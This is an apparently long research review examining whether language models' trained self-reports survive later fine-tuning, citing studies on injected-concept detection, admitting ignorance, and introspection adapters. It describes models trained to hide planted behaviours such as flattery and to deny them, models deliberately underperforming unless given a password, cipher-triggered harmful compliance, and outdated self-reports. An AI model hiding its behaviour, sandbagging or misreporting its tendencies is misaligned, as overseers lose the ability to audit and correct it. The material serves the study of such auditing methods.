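The ability came from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, and the content of the answers hardly mattered. DPO on mathematics alone gave a score of +7.8, and DPO on multilingual data alone gave +14.9. The ability was modest, since even the model trained with standard DPO noticed and correctly named the concept in only 7.0% of injections, but it arose from data unrelated to introspection. If the company's six months of training include preference training on customer conversations, some of it could strengthen this kind of report.

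In a separate experiment from the same study, the team trained finished chat models on answers that affirmed having internal states. DPO on these answers improved the models' detection of injections, but supervised training on the same data often made them claim injections whether or not there were any.

Detection depends on more than one direction in the activations. The researchers split each concept's vector into two parts, one along the direction that separated detected from undetected concepts on average, and one containing everything else. When they replaced the first part of detected concepts' vectors with that of undetected concepts, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing only the second part lowered it to 44.4%. They also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, then the opposite of that difference. The model detected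 both injections in 23.3% of the pairs, which could not happen if detection depended only on how far the activations pointed in one direction.

The researchers found a two-stage mechanism using a tool that breaks each layer's computation into many features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. Some features in later layers, called gates, make the model more likely to answer "No". One of the most important gates is active on text that precedes an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". Gates are most active when there is no injection. As an injection gets stronger, hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, become more active and together suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model reports that it noticed something.

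Resetting 200 gates to the values they have without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. A slightly smaller drop, from 38.6% to 13.8%, required resetting 441,000 evidence carriers. The circuit is therefore narrow at the gates and broad at the evidence carriers. The gates responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that later training built this part of the mechanism.

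If further training damaged the gates, the model would probably still report injections. The base model, where the gates barely work, reports injections that never happened. An engineer who tracked only how often a model reported injections might see the rate rise and not notice that the gates were damaged.

The researchers trained a single vector of 5,376 numbers on top of this circuit, in a model with 27 billion parameters. It raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points and caused no false alarms. The vector is identical in trials with and without an injection, so the distinction between them must come from the rest of the model. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly amplifies mechanisms the model already had.

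Training the vector for one kind of self-report also made others worse, as one might expect from such a small component. Gemma's success rate at recognising words that someone else had written into its answer fell from 36.3% to 16.1% with the vector. When a hint changed the model's answer on a test of general knowledge, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5% without the vector. Its answers on these tests were also about half as long.

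### Reports that refusal suppresses

Step 4 of the argument assumes that a small trained layer supports self-report, so that removing the layer removes the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a small layer that instead suppresses self-report. With injections half as strong as before, the chat version of Gemma detected 10.8% of them. After the researchers removed the model's refusal direction, it detected 63.8%. The share of injections it detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

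The same happened in four other models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Across the five models, the largest improvement in detections minus false alarms ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points. Removing a random direction instead mostly made no difference or made detection worse.

The researchers suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. They tested this by training the chat models on about 1,000 preference pairs whose better answer affirmed that something in the model plays the role of a feeling. Detection improved in all five models. Pairs that only made the model sound more emotional increased false alarms instead, and pairs that made it sound more tentative had no effect, so the content of the denial seems to matter more than the model's tone.

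Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. If it also weakens a model's habit of denying that it has internal states, the model may report more about itself after further training than before, and R, the share of the trained gain that remains, would rise above 1. Step 4 would then be wrong about which way this kind of report changes. However, the researchers removed the refusal direction on purpose. Fine-tuning on customer conversations, which would weaken refusals gradually, might not have the same effect, and any scripted denials in those conversations would strengthen the habit.

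Refusal and self-report conflict in both directions. The paper cites Rivera and Africa as finding that fine-tuning a model to detect injected vectors weakened its refusals. A developer comparing how long refusal and self-report last would first have to check how much the self-report training weakened refusals.

### Token depth in short answers

Qi's team measured how far into a harmful answer two versions of a model keep differing. Many self-reports are too short for this measurement. Bozoukov's questions call for one word ("Do you write secure or insecure code?") or a number from 0 to 100. Any change to a one-word answer has to fall at its start, so it would count as shallow by this measure no matter how much of the network produced it.

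A large change in the first word can also be unrelated to self-report. Hahami and colleagues found that an injected vector can make a small model say "yes" more often to any question. Researchers would have to compare the divergence at each position with the divergence on control questions that aren't about the model.

Longer answers have another problem. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a Qwen3 model reports the weights behind its choices as a list of attribute names and numbers, such as −50 for distance to the city centre and 100 for room size. The researchers compute a KL loss on these reports only where the model predicts part of a number. Qwen3 writes −50 as three tokens (a minus sign, a 5 and a 0), and the loss includes all three. It also includes the position after the last digit, because the model predicts there whether the number ends at 10 or continues to 100.

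This choice of format can change the average divergence even when the model has learned the same thing. Suppose such a list has 60 tokens, 15 of which belong to numbers, and training changes the model's predictions by 0.4 at each of those 15 and nowhere else. The average divergence is 0.1, with spikes scattered through the answer. If the model gave the same numbers without the attribute names, the average would be 0.4.

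Refusal avoids this problem because its opening words determine the rest. Base Llama-2 could complete a refusal once Qi's team forced it to begin with an apology. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar test of self-report, in which researchers forced Gemma to begin with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and then let it name the concept. In a set of 100 concepts, Gemma named the right one 57.7% of the time, although it reported an injection in only 39.5% of trials without the forced opening.

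The test separates a model's willingness to report something from its ability to identify it. When the team reset the gates, the model's unprompted reports fell by about three quarters, but its success at naming concepts after the forced opening fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. A model that had lost its gates' response to injections would look as if it had lost nearly everything, while most of its ability to name concepts remained. (Naming is the easier part, since adding a vector for "bread" naturally makes a model more likely to write "bread".)

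No published study appears to have measured, token by token, how self-report training changes a model's predictions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on factual knowledge, but only at the first token, so it can't show how far into a response the changes extend. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) comes closer. It examines a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra information. The two models' predictions differed most on words that express doubt. The average divergence was 0.076 over common tokens, but 0.516 for one form of "Hmm" and 0.173 for "maybe". These differences appeared wherever such words occurred, although they tended to be larger at the start of a sentence.

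Self-report training may leave a similar pattern, with the largest changes at the words that carry the facts. One test would be to word the same report in different orders, such as "Riskier, though only slightly" and "I became slightly riskier". If the divergence moved with the word "riskier", training would have changed what the model reports, but if it stayed at the beginning, training would mainly have changed how reports start. No one has run this test, so there is no direct evidence for or against the token half of step 3.

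### A hidden ability or a change of character

Shenoy and colleagues take the small size of their adapters as a sign that training draws out an ability the model already had. The fixed vector supports this, since it can't supply facts about any particular copy. The habit-related words that appeared in the middle layers without an adapter support it too. If Shenoy and colleagues are right, a little retraining should restore any reports that further training had removed.

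A small component might also change which character the model plays. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and later training makes it favour a helpful assistant. A single direction could move it towards a speaker who confesses. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly suggest that their models may adopt context-specific "self-aware personas" instead of having one general self-awareness. Shenoy's phrase "introspection mode" is also compatible with this idea.

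If an adapter makes a model play a character who likes to confess, the model should confess whether or not it has anything to confess. Shenoy's adapter often produces false confessions in models without planted habits. The team also applied an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, these models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that training. The reports therefore seem to reflect something real, though the team warn that unrelated features of the models might explain the difference. But the models usually got the details wrong, claiming that they answered badly unless they received a password, which is how models in the adapter's training set behaved.

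The evidence from injected concepts is mixed. When the researchers changed the chat format, Gemma detected injections less often but still raised no false alarms. When they presented the exchange as a story or as a conversation between people called Alice and Bob, it began to report injections that hadn't happened, so its accuracy depends partly on playing the assistant. The trained vector also made Gemma more assertive, even about words it hadn't written. But a tendency to confess can't explain why the same vector caused no false alarms on new concepts, where the model had to say "No" as reliably as "Yes".

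Both explanations can be partly true, because a character who confesses still needs facts to confess accurately, but they imply different threats to the reports. Training on six months of customer conversations teaches a model to play a polite support agent in every exchange. If accurate reports depend on another role, they could disappear even though the component that produced them is undamaged, and a prompt that restored the role might bring them back. The prompt might also bring back the false confessions, so a fair test of recovery has to include models with nothing to report.

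## Losing the knowledge and losing the ability to say it

"I can't help with that" remains the right reply to a request for bomb-making instructions even if later training makes the model bolder, slower or more polite. But to stay accurate, a self-report must change when the behavior it describes changes. If a model tells users that it avoids risks and later training makes it seek them, the report becomes false, even if the part of the network that produces it hasn't changed.

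Whether a model should refuse depends only on the request, but whether its self-report is correct depends on both the question and the model's current weights. The argument from safety training leaves out this difference because it is only about whether a trained behaviour lasts.

Whether some refusals are correct depends on what the model can do or what it knows. A model that declines to read images should stop declining once it can read them, and "I don't know" is correct only while the model doesn't know the answer. Admissions of ignorance therefore fall between ordinary refusals and reports about tendencies, and the closest precedent for the argument is about these admissions.

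### Three failures

Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. After self-report training, it takes the gamble in about 30 of 100 such choices and reports that rate accurately when asked. After six months of other training, it gambles in 60 of 100. When an engineer asks how often it would gamble, its report can fail in three ways. The model may decline to answer or deny having tendencies. It may have lost the information and either guess or repeat what people usually say about AI systems. Or it may give an outdated report of about 30 in 100.

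| Failure | What the model might answer | What a reader of the answers would notice | What new measurements of its choices would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or denial | "I have no attitude to risk" | The failure itself | A tendency that the model denies |
| Lost information | "About 45", then "about 20" | Inconsistency, if the answers vary | Answers unrelated to old or new behaviour |
| Outdated report | "About 30", every time | Nothing | Answers that match the old behaviour |

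The outdated report is the hardest to catch, because the company's own records from six months ago would confirm it. Lost information can be almost as hard to detect, because the model may settle on a stock answer such as "I'm fairly cautious", which is as consistent as an accurate report. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell these two failures apart, since a guess may happen to be 30. The engineer would need reports about many tendencies, or from many copies of the model, to see whether the errors follow the old behaviour.

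The two problems also need different remedies. A prompt or a little retraining may fix a denial, but if the model has lost the information, someone has to measure its behaviour and train it again. An outdated report could need either remedy, because the model may represent its new attitude to risk internally and still give the old figure.

### Admitting ignorance after fine-tuning

After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model became much less honest on FalseQA, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that rest on false premises. It tended to invent an answer when it should have admitted that it had none.

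When the team trained this damaged model on examples of saying "I don't know", its honesty recovered substantially within 60 gradient steps. They also trained linear probes on the model's activations to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen unanswerable question above a randomly chosen answerable one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes trained on the fine-tuned model scored highly at every layer, as did probes trained on the model before fine-tuning and applied to the fine-tuned one without adjustment.

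The team infer from this that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express its self-knowledge, but not the self-knowledge itself. They take the quick recovery as a sign that the underlying ability survived, as in the work on spurious forgetting. They add that the old probes would have stopped working if the model had lost its sense of what it knows.

They then tried to repair expression directly, by resetting some neurons to their values from before fine-tuning. To choose them, they estimated each neuron's importance to honesty, s_h, and to the new task, s_t, from the squared gradients of the loss, and ranked the neurons by

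s_h × log(s_h / s_t).

A neuron with s_h = 4 and s_t = 1 gets a priority of about 5.5, while one that matters equally to both gets zero. The team took the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had changed these neurons most, reset the half of the neurons with the highest priority, and then adjusted the reset weights to fit the rest of the network. The procedure needed 256 examples. The team measured honesty with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Average F1 across five honesty tests rose from 52.0% to 72.8%, and in a model fine-tuned on medical questions it rose from 57.2% to 73.0%. Accuracy on the new tasks barely changed.

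The paper's abstract says that the method recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty. This figure may measure improvement over the damaged model rather than the share of the loss that was recovered, because the two gains in F1 are 40% and 28% of the damaged models' scores, or about 34% on average. The main results don't include the scores from before fine-tuning that readers would need to calculate how much of the loss was recovered.

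A model can also get a high F1 score by refusing too much. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question scores 67%. Shi's team therefore report how much more often the model declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones. On FalseQA, resetting the neurons in the damaged model raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.3% but reduced this difference from 23.3 to 17.6 percentage points, so the model became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. With an even split of questions, those scores imply that the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from about 50% to 89%, and the share of answerable ones from about 26% to 71%.

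Training on "I don't know" examples had a similar effect on FalseQA, with a higher F1 and a difference of 20.9 points. The quick rebound may therefore have been partly a general readiness to decline, which requires no self-knowledge. But on the other four tests, resetting the neurons improved the model's discrimination. On questions about concepts that don't exist, for example, the difference grew from 13.8 to 35.8 points.

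The repair also does not show that honesty depends on a small component, because it changed 20% of the model's parameters and the choice of neurons mattered less than one might expect. When the team reset randomly chosen neurons and kept the adjustment step, average F1 after HotpotQA still rose to 65.4%, achieving nearly two thirds of the full repair's gain.

### What a surviving probe shows

A probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may be detecting a property of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo's *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes this objection to much of the research on whether models know what they know. One of its examples comes from SelfAware, a test Shi's team also used, which labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what the answering model knows about mountains.

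The same objection applies to FalseQA, because a false premise is false whichever model reads it. Shi's probes may have carried over from one model to the other because fine-tuning left the model able to understand the questions. Seo and colleagues propose estimating the contribution of self-knowledge by subtraction. If a probe on the full activations predicts a model's errors with 90% accuracy, and information about the questions alone gives 82%, about 8 points come from information about the model. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell from Shi's probe results how much self-knowledge survived.

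Shi's transfer result shows that fine-tuning can leave a distinction between questions intact, but it doesn't test whether the model keeps track of a change in itself. A FalseQA question has the same correct label before and after fine-tuning, so an old probe is right if its reading stays the same. The correct answer about gambling has moved from 30 to 60, so an unchanged reading would be wrong.

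A probe can also find information that the model has but doesn't use. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-reports, summarises the standard responses to this problem. Researchers can limit the probe's complexity, intervene on the direction it found to see whether behaviour changes, or look for independent evidence. Shi's team rely on the probes and the speed of recovery, and don't intervene along the probes' direction.

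*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports an extreme case of unused information. The paper repeated Hahami's injection test with nine sentences and trained a probe to find the altered one. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model before any pretraining, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. The probe could therefore read information that the untrained network couldn't use to answer anything.

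### When the representations move

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, seem at first to contradict Shi. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of invented facts and one set of news stories from after the models' training data ended, then asked questions the models had no way to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found that neither model appropriately admitted ignorance on any of the three datasets. With LoRA adapters, the models did so at most 15.2% of the time. Before fine-tuning, Llama said it knew nothing about a death that Kevin Farrell announced in April 2025, which was the Pope's. Afterwards it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

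The team plotted the final-layer activations for several kinds of question using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In the original Llama, the activations for questions about familiar facts were clearly separate from those for questions about invented ones. After full fine-tuning, they were no longer separate in the plot. The team hypothesizes that fine-tuning displaces the activations that used to lead to abstention, so that the model processes questions it can't answer as if they were answerable.

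They support this with a bound. Let A be the model's average tendency to abstain on questions it can't answer, h its final activation on such a question, and W the matrix that turns activations into token scores. If θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, then

|A(θ) − A(θ₀)| ≤ L‖W‖ × average of ‖h_θ − h_θ₀‖,

where L limits how fast the tendency can change with the scores. If L‖W‖ is 0.5 and the activations move by 0.2 on average, abstention can fall by at most 0.1. A large loss of abstention therefore requires a large movement, but a large movement need not cause any loss. The bound also allows the information to survive the move.

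Shi's and Shen's findings about representations can both be true. A plot of a few high-variance directions may miss a difference that lies along another direction, whereas a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one recovers, so even a failed linear probe would not show that the difference is absent. The teams also used different questions, and false premises may be easier to recognise than invented people.

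AUROC also misses a displacement that shifts every score equally. Suppose a probe gives answerable questions a score of 2 and unanswerable ones −2, and the model abstains whenever the score is below zero. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, the scores become 5 and 1. The probe still ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones, so its AUROC is still 1, but the model never abstains. A high AUROC for Shi's old probes is therefore compatible with the displacement that Shen's team propose. Training Shi's probes on Shen's models would test for it directly.

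The two papers' results differ more on recovery. Shen's team tried R-tuning, the basis for Shi's "I don't know" training, and the models still admitted ignorance in at most 18.9% of their answers. Differences in the data or in how the teams applied the method might explain this, but the result is a reason not to treat recovery within 60 steps as a general rule.

### Probes and reports side by side

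Several studies from 2026 compare what a probe can read from a model with what the model reports. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models on some runs but not others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked models whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Structured but Silent* (2026) examines the capabilities that a user's query calls for.

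| Study | What there was to report | Probe | Model's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Whether the activations had changed | 95.8% and 75.0% correct in two models | At chance in all eight |
| Izawa and colleagues | 16-, 8- or 4-bit weights | Nearly 100% correct in early layers | No consistent relation to the truth |
| *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, early in pretraining | Which of nine sentences had the injection | 98.3% correct | 11.1%, or chance |
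| The same, after pretraining | The same | 99.1% correct | 89.6% correct |
| *Structured but Silent* | Capabilities that a query requires | Correct when the report was wrong on 29.6% of queries | Correct when the probe was wrong on 3.6% |

The last row is a useful control because it concerns a fact about the query, namely what the query requires, so a gap between probe and report can arise even when no self-knowledge is involved. Part of the gap may come from practice, since researchers typically train a probe on hundreds of labelled examples, whereas Llama saw only four in *Structured but Silent* and the models in the other studies saw none.

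Ferrara closed the gap by giving a model similar practice. He trained a small adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 400 examples with an altered activation and 400 without. The model then answered correctly in all 200 test trials, which used directions that weren't in the training data. In this case, the information was present in the untrained model, which didn't report it until brief training taught it to.

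The adapter trained by Izawa's team learned to report the number of bits within about 600 steps, but it failed on quantization methods that were not in its training data. It failed even when the team changed only the group size, which is the number of weights that share a scaling factor. The adapter had learned to match the traces of particular methods to labels rather than to recognise quantization in general. The engineer's model could fail in the same way if training teaches it to recognise the traces that one kind of fine-tuning leaves and customer conversations leave different ones.

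Izawa's team also gave the original model text written by the quantized versions and trained a probe on the model's activations to identify the author. With three possible authors, the probe was right less than 40% of the time. After further training, models could pick out the 4-bit text over 85% of the time when they saw texts from all three versions together, but they still couldn't reliably classify a single text. An engineer would therefore have a better chance of spotting a change by comparing new answers with old ones than by looking at the new ones alone.

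A model can also give the wrong answer while its stated confidence still partly reflects the change. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-7B without training answered in every usable trial that nothing had changed. But its stated confidence was lower when something had, and separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. In the gambling example, a model might answer that its attitude to risk hasn't changed but give that answer a lower confidence rating than it used to. An engineer who recorded only the answer would miss the lower rating and count this as a complete loss.

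Test results also depend on the layer at which the injection is made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the fully pretrained model located 89.6% of injections made at the first layer, but only 37.7% of injections of the same relative strength made a few layers later. If further training changed the layer at which a model reports best, its score at the old layer would fall even if it could report just as well at the new one.

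### Confidence in Llama-3.1-8B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* provides the causal evidence that Shi's study lacks, though for a different kind of report. Metacognition means a model's ability to judge its own answers. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B how confident it was in an answer, and compared its stated confidence with how evenly it spread probability over the possible answers in a separate run. In a second task, the Delegate Game, the model had to answer a question or hand it to someone else.

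The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and further training improved the match. Training on the Delegate Game also improved it, although the game's only labels were "answer" and "delegate". Intervening on the relevant directions in the activations changed the model's stated confidence but left the accuracy of its answers mostly unchanged, so the stated confidence was based at least partly on the information in those directions.

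The researchers conclude that training routes an existing signal into the model's reports. They also found that, after training, the activations from which the model states its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty. This makes knowledge and expression harder to separate. A signal may exist in one part of a network but be missing from the part that writes the answer, and training can carry it across. Later training could undo this without affecting the original signal. A probe would then still find the knowledge at an early layer, but not just before the answer.

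*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found that models' decisions in the Delegate Game usually followed their uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did. Researchers who suspect that further training has damaged only a model's ability to report what it knows could therefore check whether the model still uses that knowledge in its decisions.

Other studies found narrower effects of training. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), models were trained either to rate their confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. If both tasks drew on the same internal estimate, training on one should have improved the other, but the gains did not reliably transfer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence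 and accuracy was 0.04 when untrained models stated their confidence and 0.73 when researchers read it from trained models with a probe. But on questions unlike the training data, the trained estimate tracked only how consistently a model answered. A model can be consistently wrong, so the estimate may seem informative on those questions even when it no longer tracks accuracy.

### Reading a tendency from the activations

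None of these probes would work unchanged on the model that has become more risk-seeking. Researchers can give one model both answerable and unanswerable questions, but a model has only one attitude to risk at a time. To train a probe for that attitude, they would need many copies of the model with different attitudes, much as Izawa's team needed copies with different numbers of bits. The probe might then detect how the researchers made each copy, so the researchers would have to test it on copies made another way. For instance, they could train it on copies made bolder with supervised examples and test it on copies made bolder with preference training.

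If the probe's results matched the new attitudes but the models' reports did not, the information would still be in the models but missing from their answers. If the reports matched each copy's earlier behaviour, they would be outdated, whatever the probe detected. If neither the probe's results nor the reports matched the old or new behaviour, the information might be gone, though a linear probe could also have missed it. No published experiment appears to have combined these measurements on models that were first trained to report on themselves and then given other training.

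## Self-reports tested after the model was changed

According to step 4 of the argument, further training should remove trained self-report before it removes other abilities. Binder and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, changed how it answers, and asked it to predict its answers again. Other teams have attached a reporting adapter to models that had already been changed, or seen accurate reports appear during training on something else.

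### A model that learned to predict itself and then changed

Binder's team took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict properties of its next answer and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the same kinds of prompt, such as "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal". None of these examples asked the model what it would say. If the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", it should now say "h" instead of "o" when asked for the second character of its answer.

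The team tested GPT-4o on new prompts to which its answers had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 but weak for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning might have made GPT-4o's answers more predictable, so the team adjusted the test set to cancel that effect. The predictions still matched the new behaviour better than the old.

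A memorised self-description would have fitted the old behaviour, so these predictions came from something that changed with the model. But they weren't very accurate, and at least 43% matched neither the old behaviour nor the new. Accuracy fell from 49.4% before the change to 35.4% afterwards, but the second test included only prompts whose answers had changed, and the model was probably already unsure about those. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the model's self-prediction worsened.

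If the model predicts itself by simulating its answer, its reports should still match its behavior after it is changed, without further training in self-report, because the question quotes the prompt. Reports about general tendencies, such as giving in to confident customers, would be harder to update this way because the model would have no specific prompt to simulate answering.

An appendix to the same paper mentions the kind of loss predicted in step 4. When the team used more than 1,000 examples to change the models' behaviour, the models lost their ability to predict their own behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples reduced the loss, but the team left them out to keep the experiment simple. The appendix gives no scores and doesn't state how many examples caused the loss or whether the models lost other abilities.

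The later training was also fairly heavy in terms of weight updates. It updated the weights after every example, so 1,000 examples produced 1,000 updates. The original self-prediction training used 30,000 examples in batches of 20, or about 1,500 updates. By the time self-prediction disappeared, the models had received a comparable number of updates on direct answers to the same kinds of prompt.

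The scoring makes the loss harder to interpret. Binder and colleagues count a prediction as wrong if the model refuses to make one or answers in the wrong form, and models without self-prediction training refused about half of these questions. If a model with 49.4% accuracy started refusing half of them again, its score would fall to about 25% even if it had lost no self-knowledge. Thousands of direct answers might also have taught the models to answer the quoted prompt instead of the question about it, so that they wrote "China" when asked for one character. Zheng and colleagues' work on spurious forgetting suggests that a little retraining would reverse either problem.

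### Attaching an adapter to a changed model

Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that three of them had helped build. AuditBench's builders gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country's interests, and then trained it not to admit to that behaviour. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

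"At least some of the time" is a weak standard, since one correct description among many false ones would meet it. In a more practical test, an AI agent used the adapter to help question each model, then submitted ten guesses about what the model was hiding. One of the ten was right for 59% of the models on average, compared with 53% for the next best method. But the other nine guesses could all be false, and the adapter is prone to false reports.

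The adapter also worked on a kind of change it had not been trained on. The team fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally with ordinary text. Only 7% to 28% of their answers described this behaviour. When another model condensed the answers into five guesses, one of the five was right 57.8% of the time. The reports described the willingness to comply but never mentioned the cipher.

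An independent test produced much less consistent results. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied an introspection adapter to eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some models to zero for others, depending on both the behaviour and the fine-tuning settings. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours the model didn't have.

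### What the order of addition shows

In all these tests the model changed first and the adapter came afterwards, which is the reverse of the engineer's case. Simple algebra narrows the difference. If W is a weight matrix of the original model, E is the change made by other training and BA is the adapter, then

(W + E) + BA = (W + BA) + E.

The left side describes what Shenoy's team did, and the right side describes a model that gets the adapter first and the change later. Both sides are the same matrix, so the two models behave identically. The AuditBench result is therefore also evidence that an adapter's effect can persist after a later change to the weights, including one that trained the model not to confess.

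But the algebra covers only changes the model learned without the adapter. In the engineer's case, the self-report component would be present throughout the six months of training on customer conversations, and it could affect what the model learned from them.

Suppose that good customer replies require a certain output to be 1, that the original model gives 0, and that the adapter adds 0.4 as a side effect. Training without the adapter raises the output by 1, so attaching the adapter afterwards brings it to 1.4. Training with the adapter in place raises the output by only 0.6, because the adapter already supplies the other 0.4, and the total is 1. If accurate self-reports depended on the extra 0.4, training with the adapter in place would have cancelled it.

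The training not to confess could also have gone differently with an adapter in place, for the same reason. The AuditBench models rarely described their hidden behaviours without an adapter, so that training had few confessions to suppress. With an adapter, they would have confessed often, and the training would have had many more to suppress. But if the adapter barely affected customer replies, the model would learn nearly the same change with or without it, and the AuditBench result would still apply.

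Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a new reporting adapter for each model, using the data from which that model had learned its hidden behaviour. The method worked only when they froze the weights that produced the behaviour while the adapter was learning; otherwise, the reports collapsed. The training was meant to improve the reports, not customer service, so it doesn't reproduce the engineer's case. But two components that work when trained separately evidently can interfere when trained together.

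Shenoy's adapter was also trained on hundreds of altered copies, so it had to learn something that worked despite many different changes. The company's model would lack this advantage, because the company trained it to describe one set of tendencies and nothing in that training rewarded coping with later changes.

Training across many copies may also affect which habits an adapter reports. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues varied when two AuditBench behaviours were added to the model. When a behaviour was added after the adapter's training, the model described it in 22% or 26% of its answers, depending on the behaviour. When the behaviour had been present throughout that training, but the adapter had never learned to report it, the model described it in only 8% or 10% of its answers. An adapter like this might report changes from six months of further training and omit older habits,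 which is roughly the opposite of an outdated report. However, two behaviours are too few to establish this pattern.

### Side effects in 213 public models

The habits in AuditBench were planted on purpose, whereas customer conversations would change a model by accident. Yoshida and colleagues studied accidental changes in 213 adapters published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each adapter modified either Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B-it, and most had nothing to do with safety research. The team gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, to each modified model and its original. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the team compared the two models' average scores in each category to see whether the modified model had become safer or riskier.

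They then trained introspection adapters to report these shifts. One was a standard adapter like Shenoy's. The other, which they call delta-aware, receives the output of the original weights and the output of the change as separate inputs. The algebra above doesn't apply to the delta-aware adapter, because it transforms the change instead of adding to it. The table shows how often each method's answer ("safer", "unchanged" or "riskier") was correct.

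| Test | Model family | Most common label | Asked directly | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6% | 12.9% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma | 53.7% | 29.4% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 26.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma | 45.0% | 23.2% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
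| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 22.3% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| | Gemma | 51.0% | 31.8% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

Compared with always giving the most common label, the standard adapter did best on models used in its training. This may not have required much introspection. A model that became riskier in nine categories has probably become riskier in the others too, so an adapter that had learned to recognise the model could give the right answer.

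For the company, the model after six months of training would be a new model. When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter was less accurate than a constant answer. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because one label is so common that a constant answer is often right. The paper also reports macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, so constant answers score poorly. By that measure the standard adapter did slightly better than random guessing, scoring 33.8 for Qwen and 36.7 for Gemma, compared with 32.5 and 31.3 for guessing.

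In this setting, the delta-aware adapter was more accurate than the constant answer by 7.9 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. The test set contained about a tenth of the 213 models, so these margins are based on roughly ten models from each family. Both adapters were more clearly useful for written reports, since in every setting models with either adapter described their changes in behaviour better than models without one.

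To see what the adapters relied on, Yoshida's team paired a model that had become safer with one that had become riskier and moved activations between them. If an adapter relies on the change itself, replacing only the output of one model's change with the other's should move its answer from "safer" towards "riskier". This had little effect with the standard adapter and sometimes moved the answer the wrong way, but the effect was larger with the delta-aware adapter. A standard adapter can therefore report a change correctly without making much direct use of it, which may be why it did so poorly on unfamiliar models.

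### Further training that builds self-report

Step 4 assumes that further training can only weaken self-report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, further training on another task first damaged self-report and then improved it. As in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the researchers trained models only to make choices for characters with random preferences. They used Qwen3 models of several sizes and tested during training whether the models could state the weights behind their choices.

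After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices closely followed the intended preferences, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though no training example included a request for a report.

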